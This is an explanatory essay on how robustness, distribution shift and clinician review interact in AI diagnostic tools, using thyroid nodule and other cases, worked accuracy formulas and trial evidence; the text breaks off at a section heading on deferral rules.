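# Robustness and Human Autonomy in AI Diagnostic Tools, and the Role of Clinician Validation

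## What robustness, autonomy and clinician validation mean in diagnosis

AI diagnostic tools are programs that take in information about a patient, such as a scan, test results or a typed description of symptoms, and return a finding, a probability or a suggested diagnosis. Health services expect a tool to give dependable answers whichever hospital, scanner or doctor it works with, and they expect the diagnosis to remain the doctor's decision. They usually try to secure both by having a clinician check the tool's output before it takes effect.

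A case in the BMJ illustrates what that check can involve. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe an endocrinologist (a specialist in glands and hormones) who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Most thyroid nodules are benign, and according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, over-calling them can lead to repeat imaging, needle biopsy, inconclusive biopsy results and potentially avoidable surgery. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag, she has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, overriding it delays cancer treatment, and the endocrinologist may be liable.

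Nodules like this one appear in up to half of people who have any neck imaging, according to Clinical Thyroidology for the Public's *The AI “goalkeeper”*, and doctors already disagree about which ones need a biopsy.

Whether the endocrinologist should trust the flag depends largely on the tool's *robustness*, its ability to stay accurate when patients, equipment, settings, users or inputs differ from those it was developed on. Her *decision authority* is her power to make, change or refuse the diagnosis. *Clinician validation* is a clinician's review of an AI output for a particular patient, ending in acceptance, correction or rejection. She does this when she weighs the flag against her own reading. Replacing or rejecting the output is an *override*. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that clinicians cannot be relied on as a failsafe.

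### From patient data to the record

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) examines an image classifier that sorts cells in digitized bone marrow smears, used in diagnosing multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells. For each cell, the classifier produces a probability for every possible type. In Gitau's example, a borderline cell gets 52% for "plasma cell" and 48% for "precursor B-cell". By convention, the software reports only the most likely type, so the pathologist reads "plasma cell" and can't tell that the two probabilities were nearly equal.

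That matters because the diagnosis rests partly on a count. The criteria that Gitau cites require plasma cells from a single abnormal clone to make up at least 10% of the marrow. In an invented example that treats every plasma cell as clonal, a smear holds 500 cells, of which 46 are clearly plasma cells and five others have a 52% probability of being plasma cells, according to the classifier. Counting all five gives 51 plasma cells, or 10.2%, which meets the threshold. But the classifier's probabilities imply that only two or three of the five are plasma cells, which would put the smear just under 10%.

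This reasoning assumes that the 52% is accurate. A tool has good *calibration* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the cases it gives a 10% probability of disease should have the disease. Gitau cites research in which modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to wrong answers too often.

A clinician then reviews the tool's output. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes a prostate MRI tool whose assessments radiologists can confirm, modify or reject, using patient information the algorithm didn't have. The result becomes a diagnosis on file only after this review. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, the most common arrangement in radiology is for the radiologist to edit the AI's output before it enters the official record. Gitau wants this review to require explicit, documented confirmation,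 and wants the interface to make disagreeing easy, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In the thyroid case, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing because the clinician must justify an override.

Other tools fit this sequence less neatly. A *risk score* uses measurements and records to estimate the chance of an event, such as a patient deteriorating in an emergency department. A radiologist can look at the part of a scan that a classifier has marked, but a probability has no equivalent to inspect, so the clinician can only judge whether it fits the patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, while emergency risk scores are often unregulated local products.

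In many cases, they also place generative AI in primary care outside regulation, because so much of it is general-purpose software. This includes *conversational language models*, which produce text in reply to text. Their input is whatever the user types, and their output is an argument in fluent prose rather than the label a classifier gives. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models invent facts, misread intentions when a question is ambiguous, and persist in error. In one example it cites, GPT-4, now an old model, miscalculated the correlation between a patient's salt intake and blood pressure and kept to the wrong result until a professor supplied the formula. Someone reviewing such a system is therefore partly reviewing a conversation they helped to shape.

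### Robustness and what erodes it

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" in several senses. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) defines the classical sense as maintaining high accuracy under conditions that the training data may not have contained. It also describes resistance to adversarial attack, where someone deliberately alters data to cause errors, and tolerance of wrong labels in the training data. The classical sense usually matters most to a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, because accuracy can fall under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

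Wang and colleagues report that most medical data are highly sensitive to the make and model of the device, the image acquisition protocol and the reconstruction settings. *The human variable* (2026) points out that diagnostic performance in thyroid ultrasound also varies with the operator's experience and scanning technique. *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* likewise warns of shifts between vendors and devices, and reports that the AI's measurements in one dimension were off by about 1 mm. Doctors use nodule size to decide on biopsy or follow-up, so even an error this small can change a patient's care when the nodule is near the cut-off.

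The same specialty provides a documented example of a tool doing worse in a new setting. Sengul and Sengul (2026), in *Viewpoint on preliminary analysis of artificial intelligence-based thyroid nodule evaluation*, discuss a study that moved AI decision support from expert referral centres to general endocrinology, where fewer nodules are cancerous. The study's conclusion was that the AI, used alone rather than as an adjunct, may overestimate risk. Sengul and Sengul find this sobering but treat it with caution because the analysis was retrospective and used static images.

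A change of setting can do this without any fault in the software. For example, an imaginary tool flags 90% of cancers (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of benign nodules (its specificity).

| | Referral centre | General clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 nodules | 300 | 50 |
| Cancers flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Benign nodules flagged | 140 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 19% |
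| Overall accuracy | 83% | 80.5% |

Sensitivity and specificity are identical in both columns, and overall accuracy barely differs. But two in three flags are correct at the referral centre, compared with fewer than one in five at the clinic. If the tool gives a probability of cancer with each flag, and those probabilities were well calibrated at the centre, they are far too high at the clinic. An endocrinologist who knows only the tool's published accuracy therefore knows very little about how likely a flag is to be correct for her own patients.

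Users can also cause shift. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, contrasts ChatGPT's score of more than 95% on the US medical licensing exam with a study in which chatbots interacting with real people reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases. These are different tests, so the gap does not precisely measure lost accuracy. It does suggest that scores on tidy written questions are a poor guide to how well chatbots diagnose people who describe their own symptoms.

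A tool that passes one year may not pass the next. Sanderson and colleagues note that accuracy can decay as the data drift over time, and that retraining on new data without thorough testing can introduce new faults.

### Whose autonomy

"Autonomy" causes confusion in this field because it can mean the doctor's freedom, the patient's freedom or the machine's independence. Here, "human autonomy" mostly means the clinician's decision authority, while *patient autonomy* is the patient's right to make informed choices about their own care. Often both are upheld, but not always. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag and never mentions it, she has exercised her full decision authority, but the patient, who might have wanted the biopsy, has had no say.

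When a company advertises an "autonomous" tool, it generally means *unsupervised operation*, in which the tool issues a result that no clinician checks for that case. This is different from human autonomy. More independence for the tool usually means less autonomy for the clinician, which is a good reason not to describe machines as autonomous.

"Validation" also has two meanings. A *clinical validation study* tests a tool's accuracy on patient data, before or after release, by comparing its outputs with a *reference standard*, the diagnosis that the researchers treat as correct. The study estimates the tool's error rate across many patients, whereas clinician validation is a clinician's decision about one patient's result. A hospital can't tell from the study whether a particular flag is wrong, and an endocrinologist who reviews that flag doesn't learn how often the tool makes errors. People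 can easily offer one kind of validation as a substitute for the other, for instance by answering doubts about a tool's performance on local scanners with a promise that a doctor will look at every result.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, argue that researchers should judge thyroid AI by the decisions it changes as well as its diagnostic accuracy. Studies would then also measure how clinicians respond to the AI.

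### How much the clinician does

At the lowest level of machine involvement, the tool advises and the clinician decides. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* describes software of this type, which suggests who needs a biopsy, when to rescan and whom to refer for surgery. Its suggestions are for reference only, and a licensed clinician must confirm the diagnosis.

Where clinicians approve each output, the tool produces a draft that takes effect only when a clinician signs it. The Medical Protection Society (2025), which represents doctors and dentists in legal matters, says that under most current frameworks a clinician supervises, validates and signs off what the AI produces. Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs. In practice,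 advice and approval can be hard to tell apart. Hardian Health, a consultancy that works for makers of medical software, complains in *Clinician in the AI Loop* that manufacturers often leave it vague whether the clinician should evaluate the case independently first or may rely on the output. A clinician who opens the AI's answer first may have no independent reading to compare with it, unlike the endocrinologist, who had her own when she saw the flag.

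A system can also refer only some cases to a clinician, which is called *deferral*. Gitau recommends this for bone marrow cells that are ambiguous to the classifier. If a clinician still signs off the remaining cases, deferral only directs attention to the hard ones. If nobody reviews them, the tool operates unsupervised on every case it keeps, however carefully a specialist handles the referred cases.

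Finally, clinicians may supervise the system as a whole without checking every result. Hardian Health, a consultancy, gives the example of an Oxipit tool that reports normal chest X-rays and removes them from radiologists' worklists, while people regularly audit a sample. Hardian's enthusiasm should be discounted because Oxipit is its client. Audits can show that errors are becoming more common, but they don't help a patient whose misread X-ray wasn't in the sample.

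General guidance does not settle which arrangement is right for which task. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the Australian government's current advice to organisations of all kinds, calls for oversight that matches the system's autonomy and the stakes, with automated monitoring as an option at the low end and mandatory human review at the high end. A chest X-ray that looks normal could belong at either end, because nearly all such X-rays are uneventful but a missed tumour is among the most serious errors.

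An arrangement's label is also a poor guide to whether the clinician can do the job. A 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised in the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, lists four things a clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. An endocrinologist with full authority but only four minutes per patient probably lacks the time to assess the outputs.

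### What the ethics principles ask for

Published AI principles cover both dependable tools and human control. Two of the eight principles in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) are that AI systems should respect "the autonomy of individuals" and that they should "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose". Sanderson and colleagues treat the second as close to robustness. Human oversight comes under a separate principle, accountability, so a doctor's decision authority appears in the Australian text mainly as a question of who is responsible for the outcome.

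The government's 2025 guidance has since condensed this material into six practices. Two adjacent ones are "test and monitor" and "maintain human control". In the longer version, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre explains the first in terms of quality and reliability.

WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health treats the clinician's role as a matter of autonomy. Protecting autonomy means that "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions", according to the text reprinted by ICTworks, a website on technology in development work. The Asian Development Bank's version of the principle also covers privacy and the patient's informed consent, so it combines decision authority with patient autonomy. UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reports that WHO also warns about distribution shift, though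 not under that name, because systems trained mainly on people in high-income countries may perform poorly elsewhere.

Neither body says which demand should give way when they conflict. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), in the edition issued by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists WHO's six principles with autonomy first and safety second, but gives no rule of precedence. This is normal for such documents, and it leaves the choice to those who apply them. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) observe in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that without organisational policies, individual developers settle such conflicts ad hoc, according to their own knowledge and preferences. Those developers will find little written guidance on this particular conflict. The 2023 catalogue by Sanderson and colleagues covers ten interactions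 between ethical aims, several involving robustness but none involving human autonomy. They left out accountability, which includes human oversight in the Australian principles, partly because it is hard to quantify.

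## Where the two aims conflict, and when an override helps

The published principles leave hospitals and developers to decide what to do when robustness conflicts with the clinician's authority to make decisions. Many ways of making a tool more robust, such as improving its training data or testing it on the hospital's own scanners, don't reduce that authority. But clinicians also vary in their judgments. Two endocrinologists can disagree about whether to biopsy the same thyroid nodule, and if both can freely overrule the tool, much of that disagreement will affect their patients' care. The conflict starts when a developer or hospital tries to reduce this variation by limiting what clinicians can do.

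### Ways of limiting the clinician

To turn a classifier's probability into a recommendation, someone must choose a threshold. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tool recommends follow-up if the probability of cancer exceeds a set level, say 80%. Programmers often choose this threshold, and the doctor sees the recommendation but not the threshold or the probability. With a fixed threshold, the same result leads to the same advice in every clinic, and many people want this consistency. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, every group expected AI to make diagnosis more consistent, and one clinician saw it as a safeguard against incompetent colleagues.

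Setting a threshold also involves a value judgement. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* that when a team tunes a system to catch more disease and accepts more false alarms in return, it puts some values ahead of others. A doctor who can't see the threshold has no way to question that choice.

Developers can also lock the output. If a thyroid tool measures a nodule and users can't move the measuring points, everyone gets the same size from the same image, and nobody can reduce it by a millimetre to avoid a biopsy. But users also can't correct a bad measurement, even one that wrongly puts a nodule over the biopsy cut-off. Makers of conversational models face a similar choice over how much a doctor's typed suggestions should be allowed to change the answer.

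A mandatory stop halts the work until the clinician meets some condition. For example, software might prevent an endocrinologist from closing the report on a flagged nodule until she gives a reason for leaving it alone. That takes her a minute. If only the head of department can clear the flag, the decision is no longer hers. Stops can also constrain the AI system. The Hindustan Times column *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, written by a doctor, describes UpDoc, an insulin-dosing system that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025. Clinicians set its targets and limits, and it may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help.

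Finally, a hospital can remove the clinician from the case altogether. This eliminates variation between clinicians, but also the chance that one of them notices a mistake. If the model then becomes less accurate on a new scanner, all the additional errors affect patients.

All four measures make the process more repeatable, but they don't make the model more accurate. If the threshold is wrong for a clinic's patients, the measures will make the clinic apply that threshold more consistently without correcting it.

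### What an override can add

Letting clinicians freely override an AI tool makes diagnoses inconsistent again. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that the benefit of AI in reading images varies from clinician to clinician, in ways that researchers do not yet fully understand. Two hospitals using the same software may therefore get different results.

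The classic reason for allowing overrides predates medical AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the book's most famous example. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on any given Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, but the table doesn't include it.

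Clinicians sometimes have decisive information that the tool lacks. An endocrinologist may have an old scan from another hospital showing that the nodule hasn't changed in ten years, while the tool has only today's image. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends that clinics record and analyse overrides for this reason. A pattern of overrides may reveal a contraindication missing from the model, a patient preference, an obstacle in the workflow or an error in the model.

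Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something unusual, but he did not conclude that experts should overrule the table whenever they liked. He wanted to count how often such insights were correct. The counts have mostly gone against the clinicians. Recht cites a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons, in which mechanical rules were clearly better in 46%, the two methods were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a later set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were better in 52% and clinicians in 10%. Meehl's own questions were mostly about behaviour, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, so these figures don't apply directly to reading scans.

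Recht thinks the rules of the contest largely explain the result. Meehl gave the expert and the formula the same data, restricted them to questions with a few possible answers, and scored both on their average performance. Patients with identical data are then indistinguishable, so if the score is simple accuracy, the best policy is to give them all the answer that is most often right for that group.

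For example, imagine 100 patients whose records match in every respect, of whom 90 have benign nodules and ten have cancerous ones. Calling every nodule benign is right 90 times. A clinician who has only the same records and calls ten of the nodules cancerous will, on average, be right about one of those ten and right 82 times overall. To do better than calling every nodule benign, she needs reliable information that isn't in the records.

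*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) tests whether physicians have useful information that an algorithm lacks. It groups patients whom the algorithm can't tell apart, then checks whether physicians' judgement improves the predictions within each group. Across 724 patients, adding that judgement reduced the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement. The results suggested that using physicians' judgement selectively might still help, as one would expect if physicians often have such information about patients in some groups but rarely in others.

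Meehl's argument has two limits, one favoring the doctor and the other the software. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is causing a patient's unexplained symptoms. But Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, so the software has access to many facts that only the doctor would once have known. Knowing about a patient's broken leg no longer gives the doctor an advantage if it is recorded in the chart.

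### When review improves accuracy

Whether overrides help overall depends on how many broken legs clinicians find and how many they imagine. A short formula makes this precise.

Let p be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of cases it gets right. Let c be the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the clinician spoils. After review, the correct diagnoses consist of the right answers that the clinician left alone, p(1 − f), and the wrong answers that she put right, (1 − p)c. Final accuracy is therefore:

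p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting p gives the change due to review, which is (1 − p)c − pf. Review helps only if (1 − p)c exceeds pf.

The table applies this to 10,000 cases reviewed by a clinician who corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and changes one in 20 of its correct answers to wrong ones (f = 0.05). These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
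|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 97% | 150 | 485 | 93.65% |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row. Her overrides raise accuracy with the two weaker tools and lower it with the strongest, because a more accurate AI leaves her fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that she might change to wrong ones. Her overrides break even when the tool's accuracy is c/(c + f), or about 91% here. With the 97% tool, even a clinician who caught every error would lower accuracy to 95.15% if she still wrongly changed one correct answer in 20. If she caught half the errors, she could wrongly change only about 1.5% of the correct answers before accuracy fell below the tool's own.

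In practice, c and f probably change as tools improve. The errors that remain at 97% may be harder to spot than those at 90%, which would lower c. A clinician who knows that the tool is nearly always right may also override it less often, lowering both c and f.

Distribution shift makes the first row important. A tool that is 97% accurate in the developer's tests might be 80% accurate in a clinic with different scanners and patients. This clinician's overrides would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points at the developer's hospital and raise it by six at the clinic. A hospital that hasn't tested the tool on its own patients doesn't know which situation applies. If it relies on the published 97% and blocks overrides, it may be removing a safeguard where the tool performs worst.

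Accuracy after review is also a poor guide to what the reviewers are doing. With the 90% tool, a clinician who never changes a correct answer to a wrong one and corrects only one error in 20 reaches 90.5% too. She accepts nearly all of the tool's answers, whereas the clinician in the table overrides at least 950 of the 10,000 cases. To tell them apart, a hospital would have to log each override and find out later which answer was right.

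The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. In the last row, the clinician fixes 150 wrong answers and spoils 485 correct ones. If the 150 were missed cancers and the 485 were needless repeat scans, review would be worthwhile to anyone who considers a missed cancer more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless scan. If the two kinds of error were swapped, the harm would be far greater than the drop in accuracy suggests. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, describes *decision curve analysis* as an established way to handle this. The method weighs the harms of false positives and false negatives across a range of thresholds.

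### Clinician alone, AI alone and both together

The most cited trial on this question compared doctors with a chatbot, doctors without one, and the chatbot alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, and the other half had only conventional resources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses considered, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

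This result is weaker evidence than it seems that doctors make a good AI less accurate. The doctors never reviewed the answers that scored 92%. They typed their own questions into a chat window, and a fifth of the chatbot group had never used ChatGPT before, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the AI-only runs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the result rules out a large benefit from the chatbot but not a modest one, and that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors' attachment to their first impressions.

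*From Tool to Teammate* addressed the prompting problem with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a doctor, and tested it in another randomised trial. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the 70 physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI as a second opinion and 85% when the AI gave the first opinion. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than either assisted group. Most of the gap in the earlier trial therefore seems to have been avoidable, but there was no sign that the doctors improved on the AI's score.

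Larger reviews show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 experiments from many fields. On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). Combinations did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as one would expect from the formula.

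Those experiments mostly involved older, non-generative AI. The same researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find studies of generative AI and extract the results. Its October 2026 edition covers 420 papers. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their agents can make errors and that results vary greatly between experiments. The second comparison also relies on hindsight, because a hospital has to choose an arrangement before it knows whether people or AI would do better alone.

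The Hindustan Times column cites an analysis of 52 health care studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both members working separately. The column doesn't name the analysis. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues that appears to be the same one, since it also covered 52 studies and found that teams beat both members less often than expected. According to that account, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed over to the other.

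Clinicians usually perform better with AI than without it, but adding a clinician often doesn't improve on AI alone. People debating clinician validation sometimes cite the first finding as though it proved the second. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human-AI teams, but researchers usually measured short-term task performance and rarely measured patient outcomes. For language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, and they call the evidence preliminary.

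Review can help more when the clinician and the AI are about equally good. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) summarises 11 prospective studies of melanoma, in which dermatologists caught 78.6% of cases and AI about 80%. A dermatologist could correct many of the AI's errors if the two miss different melanomas, but few if they miss the same ones.

### The argument for removing the clinician

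In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued from this evidence in the medical journal JAMA that where AI is consistently better than doctors, asking doctors to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. The opening of their essay, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, states that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and the choice of tests.

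Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two further parts of their case. People, especially experts, tend to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which means a high f in the formula. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to catch its errors, which means a falling c. The essay cites a test on 377 complex cases in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians who worked through 302 of the cases.

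These are serious arguments, and the belief that a person with a computer always beats either one alone looks hard to defend. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls that belief the "fundamental theorem of informatics" and says recent results contradict it. But nearly all of the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulations, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out. Emanuel and his three co-authors also make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Two of the four have commercial interests in the outcome, since one runs an AI clinic company and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI.

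Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that doing better on a measurable task may not make patients better off. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. The trial shows that a gain in diagnostic quality does not guarantee better outcomes, but it did not test AI working alone, since the system assisted clinicians. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* gives an older example from ovarian cancer, in which doctors detected a rise in a blood marker earlier and started chemotherapy sooner, but patients did not live longer.

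The essay's claim also depends on AI being "consistently" superior. A hospital can establish that only by testing the tool and its own clinicians on its own patients, and the result might no longer hold if the scanner or patient population changes. The hospital also cannot assume that adding more AI will make up for the missing clinician reviewer. *Beyond autonomy*, an opinion piece against unsupervised medical AI, cites Stanford research in which combining the best individual AI agents cut diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%.

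A less drastic option is to divide the work between clinician and AI. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for a clear separation between the AI's role and the radiologist's. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support, since teams that divided the labour did better relative to their best member than teams that didn't. They describe this finding as exploratory because the experiments may have differed in other ways too. Dividing the work by case also requires a good rule for assigning each case.

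### What kind of conflict this is

Better accuracy data wouldn't settle every dispute over overrides, because people want different things from a diagnosis. *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) reviews 115 papers on values in medical AI, identifies 44 conflicts between values, and distinguishes three categories of conflict.

In a *personal* conflict, one person holds two values that the technology can't fully satisfy. Their example is a navigation aid for people with dementia. Almost anyone using it would want both freedom and safety, but more freedom to choose a route brings more risk of getting lost in traffic. An endocrinologist has a personal conflict if they want a tool that gives every colleague the same answer but also want to be able to change that answer.

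*Interpersonal* or *intercommunal* conflicts are between people or groups. For example, radiologists might want an algorithm they can inspect, while their patients care more about its accuracy. Hospital managers who want uniform biopsy rates may also clash with doctors who want to decide case by case.

In a *definitional* conflict, people define the same value differently. "Robust" could mean that two patients with the same scan get the same answer, or that each patient gets the right answer. A fixed threshold gives patients with the same scan the same answer, but that answer may be wrong for some of them.

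Victor and Bélisle-Pipon found three kinds of response to conflicts between values. Designers can add an ethical theory that ranks the values, though this won't persuade anyone who rejects the theory. They can gather evidence about what people want, for instance through a citizens' jury, whose members learn about a question and deliberate before reaching a conclusion. They can also try to bypass the conflict.

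In a survey, Jakesch and colleagues asked a representative US sample, a group of online workers and a group of AI practitioners which value developers should put first when two conflict. One scenario involved a clinic whose AI automatically adjusts thousands of treatment plans. Across the scenarios, all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy. But the survey described autonomy as people's control over their own lives, which is closer to patient autonomy than to decision authority, so the result doesn't show public support for restricting doctors. More generally, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon point out that evidence of what people value doesn't always show what they ought to value.

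One way to avoid a conflict is to ask what purpose a value serves. If people want a transparent algorithm only so that someone is accountable for its results, a hospital can accept an opaque one and ensure accountability another way. Similarly, someone who wants clinicians to have the final say only because they catch errors should be willing to give that up if their overrides introduce more errors than they correct. But many people also want a human to answer for the decision. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the inability to bear responsibility among AI's weaknesses, and higher accuracy doesn't remove that weakness. Arguments about overrides often remain unresolved because one side values clinicians' authority as a way to catch errors, while the other values it for its own sake.

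The other bypass is *value flexibility*, which means designing a system to adapt to different people's values. The dementia aid could have one setting for users who put safety first and another for those who put freedom first. This works well when people want different things, but it doesn't help someone who wants two things that the technology can't deliver together.

### One threshold, or one for each patient

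McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued for value flexibility using IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. She warned that medicine could slide back towards paternalism if developers build fixed, hidden value judgements into such a system. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* gives an example of such a judgement. Most algorithms recommend whichever treatment maximises life expectancy, but a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain.

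Kathleen Creel, an ethicist, and her colleagues made a similar argument about diagnosis in a commentary that Stanford HAI summarises. They compare three arrangements. In the first, the tool applies one hidden threshold to everyone. In the second, the tool sets a personal threshold based on the patient's attitude to risk and makes the recommendation itself. In the third, the tool also tells the doctor the probability of disease, and the doctor decides on follow-up in light of what the patient wants. Creel and her colleagues recommend the third, as did patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University, who rejected arrangements that left the doctor out. The second arrangement respects the patient's values but removes the doctor's judgement, so protecting patient autonomy does not guarantee that the doctor keeps authority over the decision.

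Suppose a needless biopsy does harm H, leaving a cancer alone does harm M, and the probability that a nodule is cancer is q. The expected harm is then (1 − q)H for a biopsy and qM for leaving the nodule alone, so a biopsy is the better choice when q is above the threshold H/(H + M).

A patient who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy should therefore have a threshold of 10%, and one who considers it three times as bad should have a threshold of 25%. If both have a nodule with a 15% probability of cancer, only the first should have the biopsy. A tool that gives both the same advice is consistent, but its advice is wrong for one of them. The 80% threshold in Stanford HAI's illustration would suit only someone who considers needless follow-up four times as bad as a missed cancer.

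The case for a standard threshold is mostly practical. According to *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a threshold should specify what happens above and below it, how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable, how often to repeat the test, and whether the resulting action is reversible. Specifying all this is hard for one threshold and harder when each patient has a different one. Creel and her colleagues propose setting each patient's threshold with a short questionnaire about hypothetical outcomes. If patients would answer differently on another day, or if the wording sways them, personal thresholds bring back some of the arbitrary variation that the standard one removed.

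But a standard threshold still reflects somebody's values. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI offers a chance to state openly the values behind a decision, which doctors have often left unspoken. A hospital could publish a default threshold and the trade-off it implies, and let patients ask for a different one.

Creel's third arrangement also shows that a developer can safely lock the probability, which describes the nodule and should not depend on who is asking. The developer can test and calibrate it. The threshold, however, depends on the patient, so hospitals that count overrides need to distinguish disagreements about the probability from disagreements about the threshold. If a tool with a 10% threshold flags the second patient's nodule and her doctor leaves it alone, an auditor could record that the override spoiled the tool's answer, even though nobody disputed the 15% probability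 and the patient got what she wanted.

This works only if the probability is accurate for the doctor's own patients. If the referral centre and the general clinic in the earlier table differ only in how common cancer is, a result that correctly means a 30% chance of cancer at the centre means about 5% at the clinic. A clinic patient whose threshold for a biopsy is 25% would see "30%" and agree to one she would decline if she knew the accurate figure.

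## How a system decides which cases go to a clinician

A biopsy threshold determines what happens to a nodule after someone has assessed it, but a hospital can also set thresholds that determine whether a clinician assesses it at all.

In this kind of deferral, the model first gives each case a score, such as a probability of cancer. The system compares the score with thresholds, then either issues a decision or refers the case to a clinician. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a version with two thresholds for yes-or-no questions. If the thresholds are 5% and 90%, the system clears a nodule with a 2% probability of cancer, flags one at 95% and refers one at 40%.

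### Chow's rule

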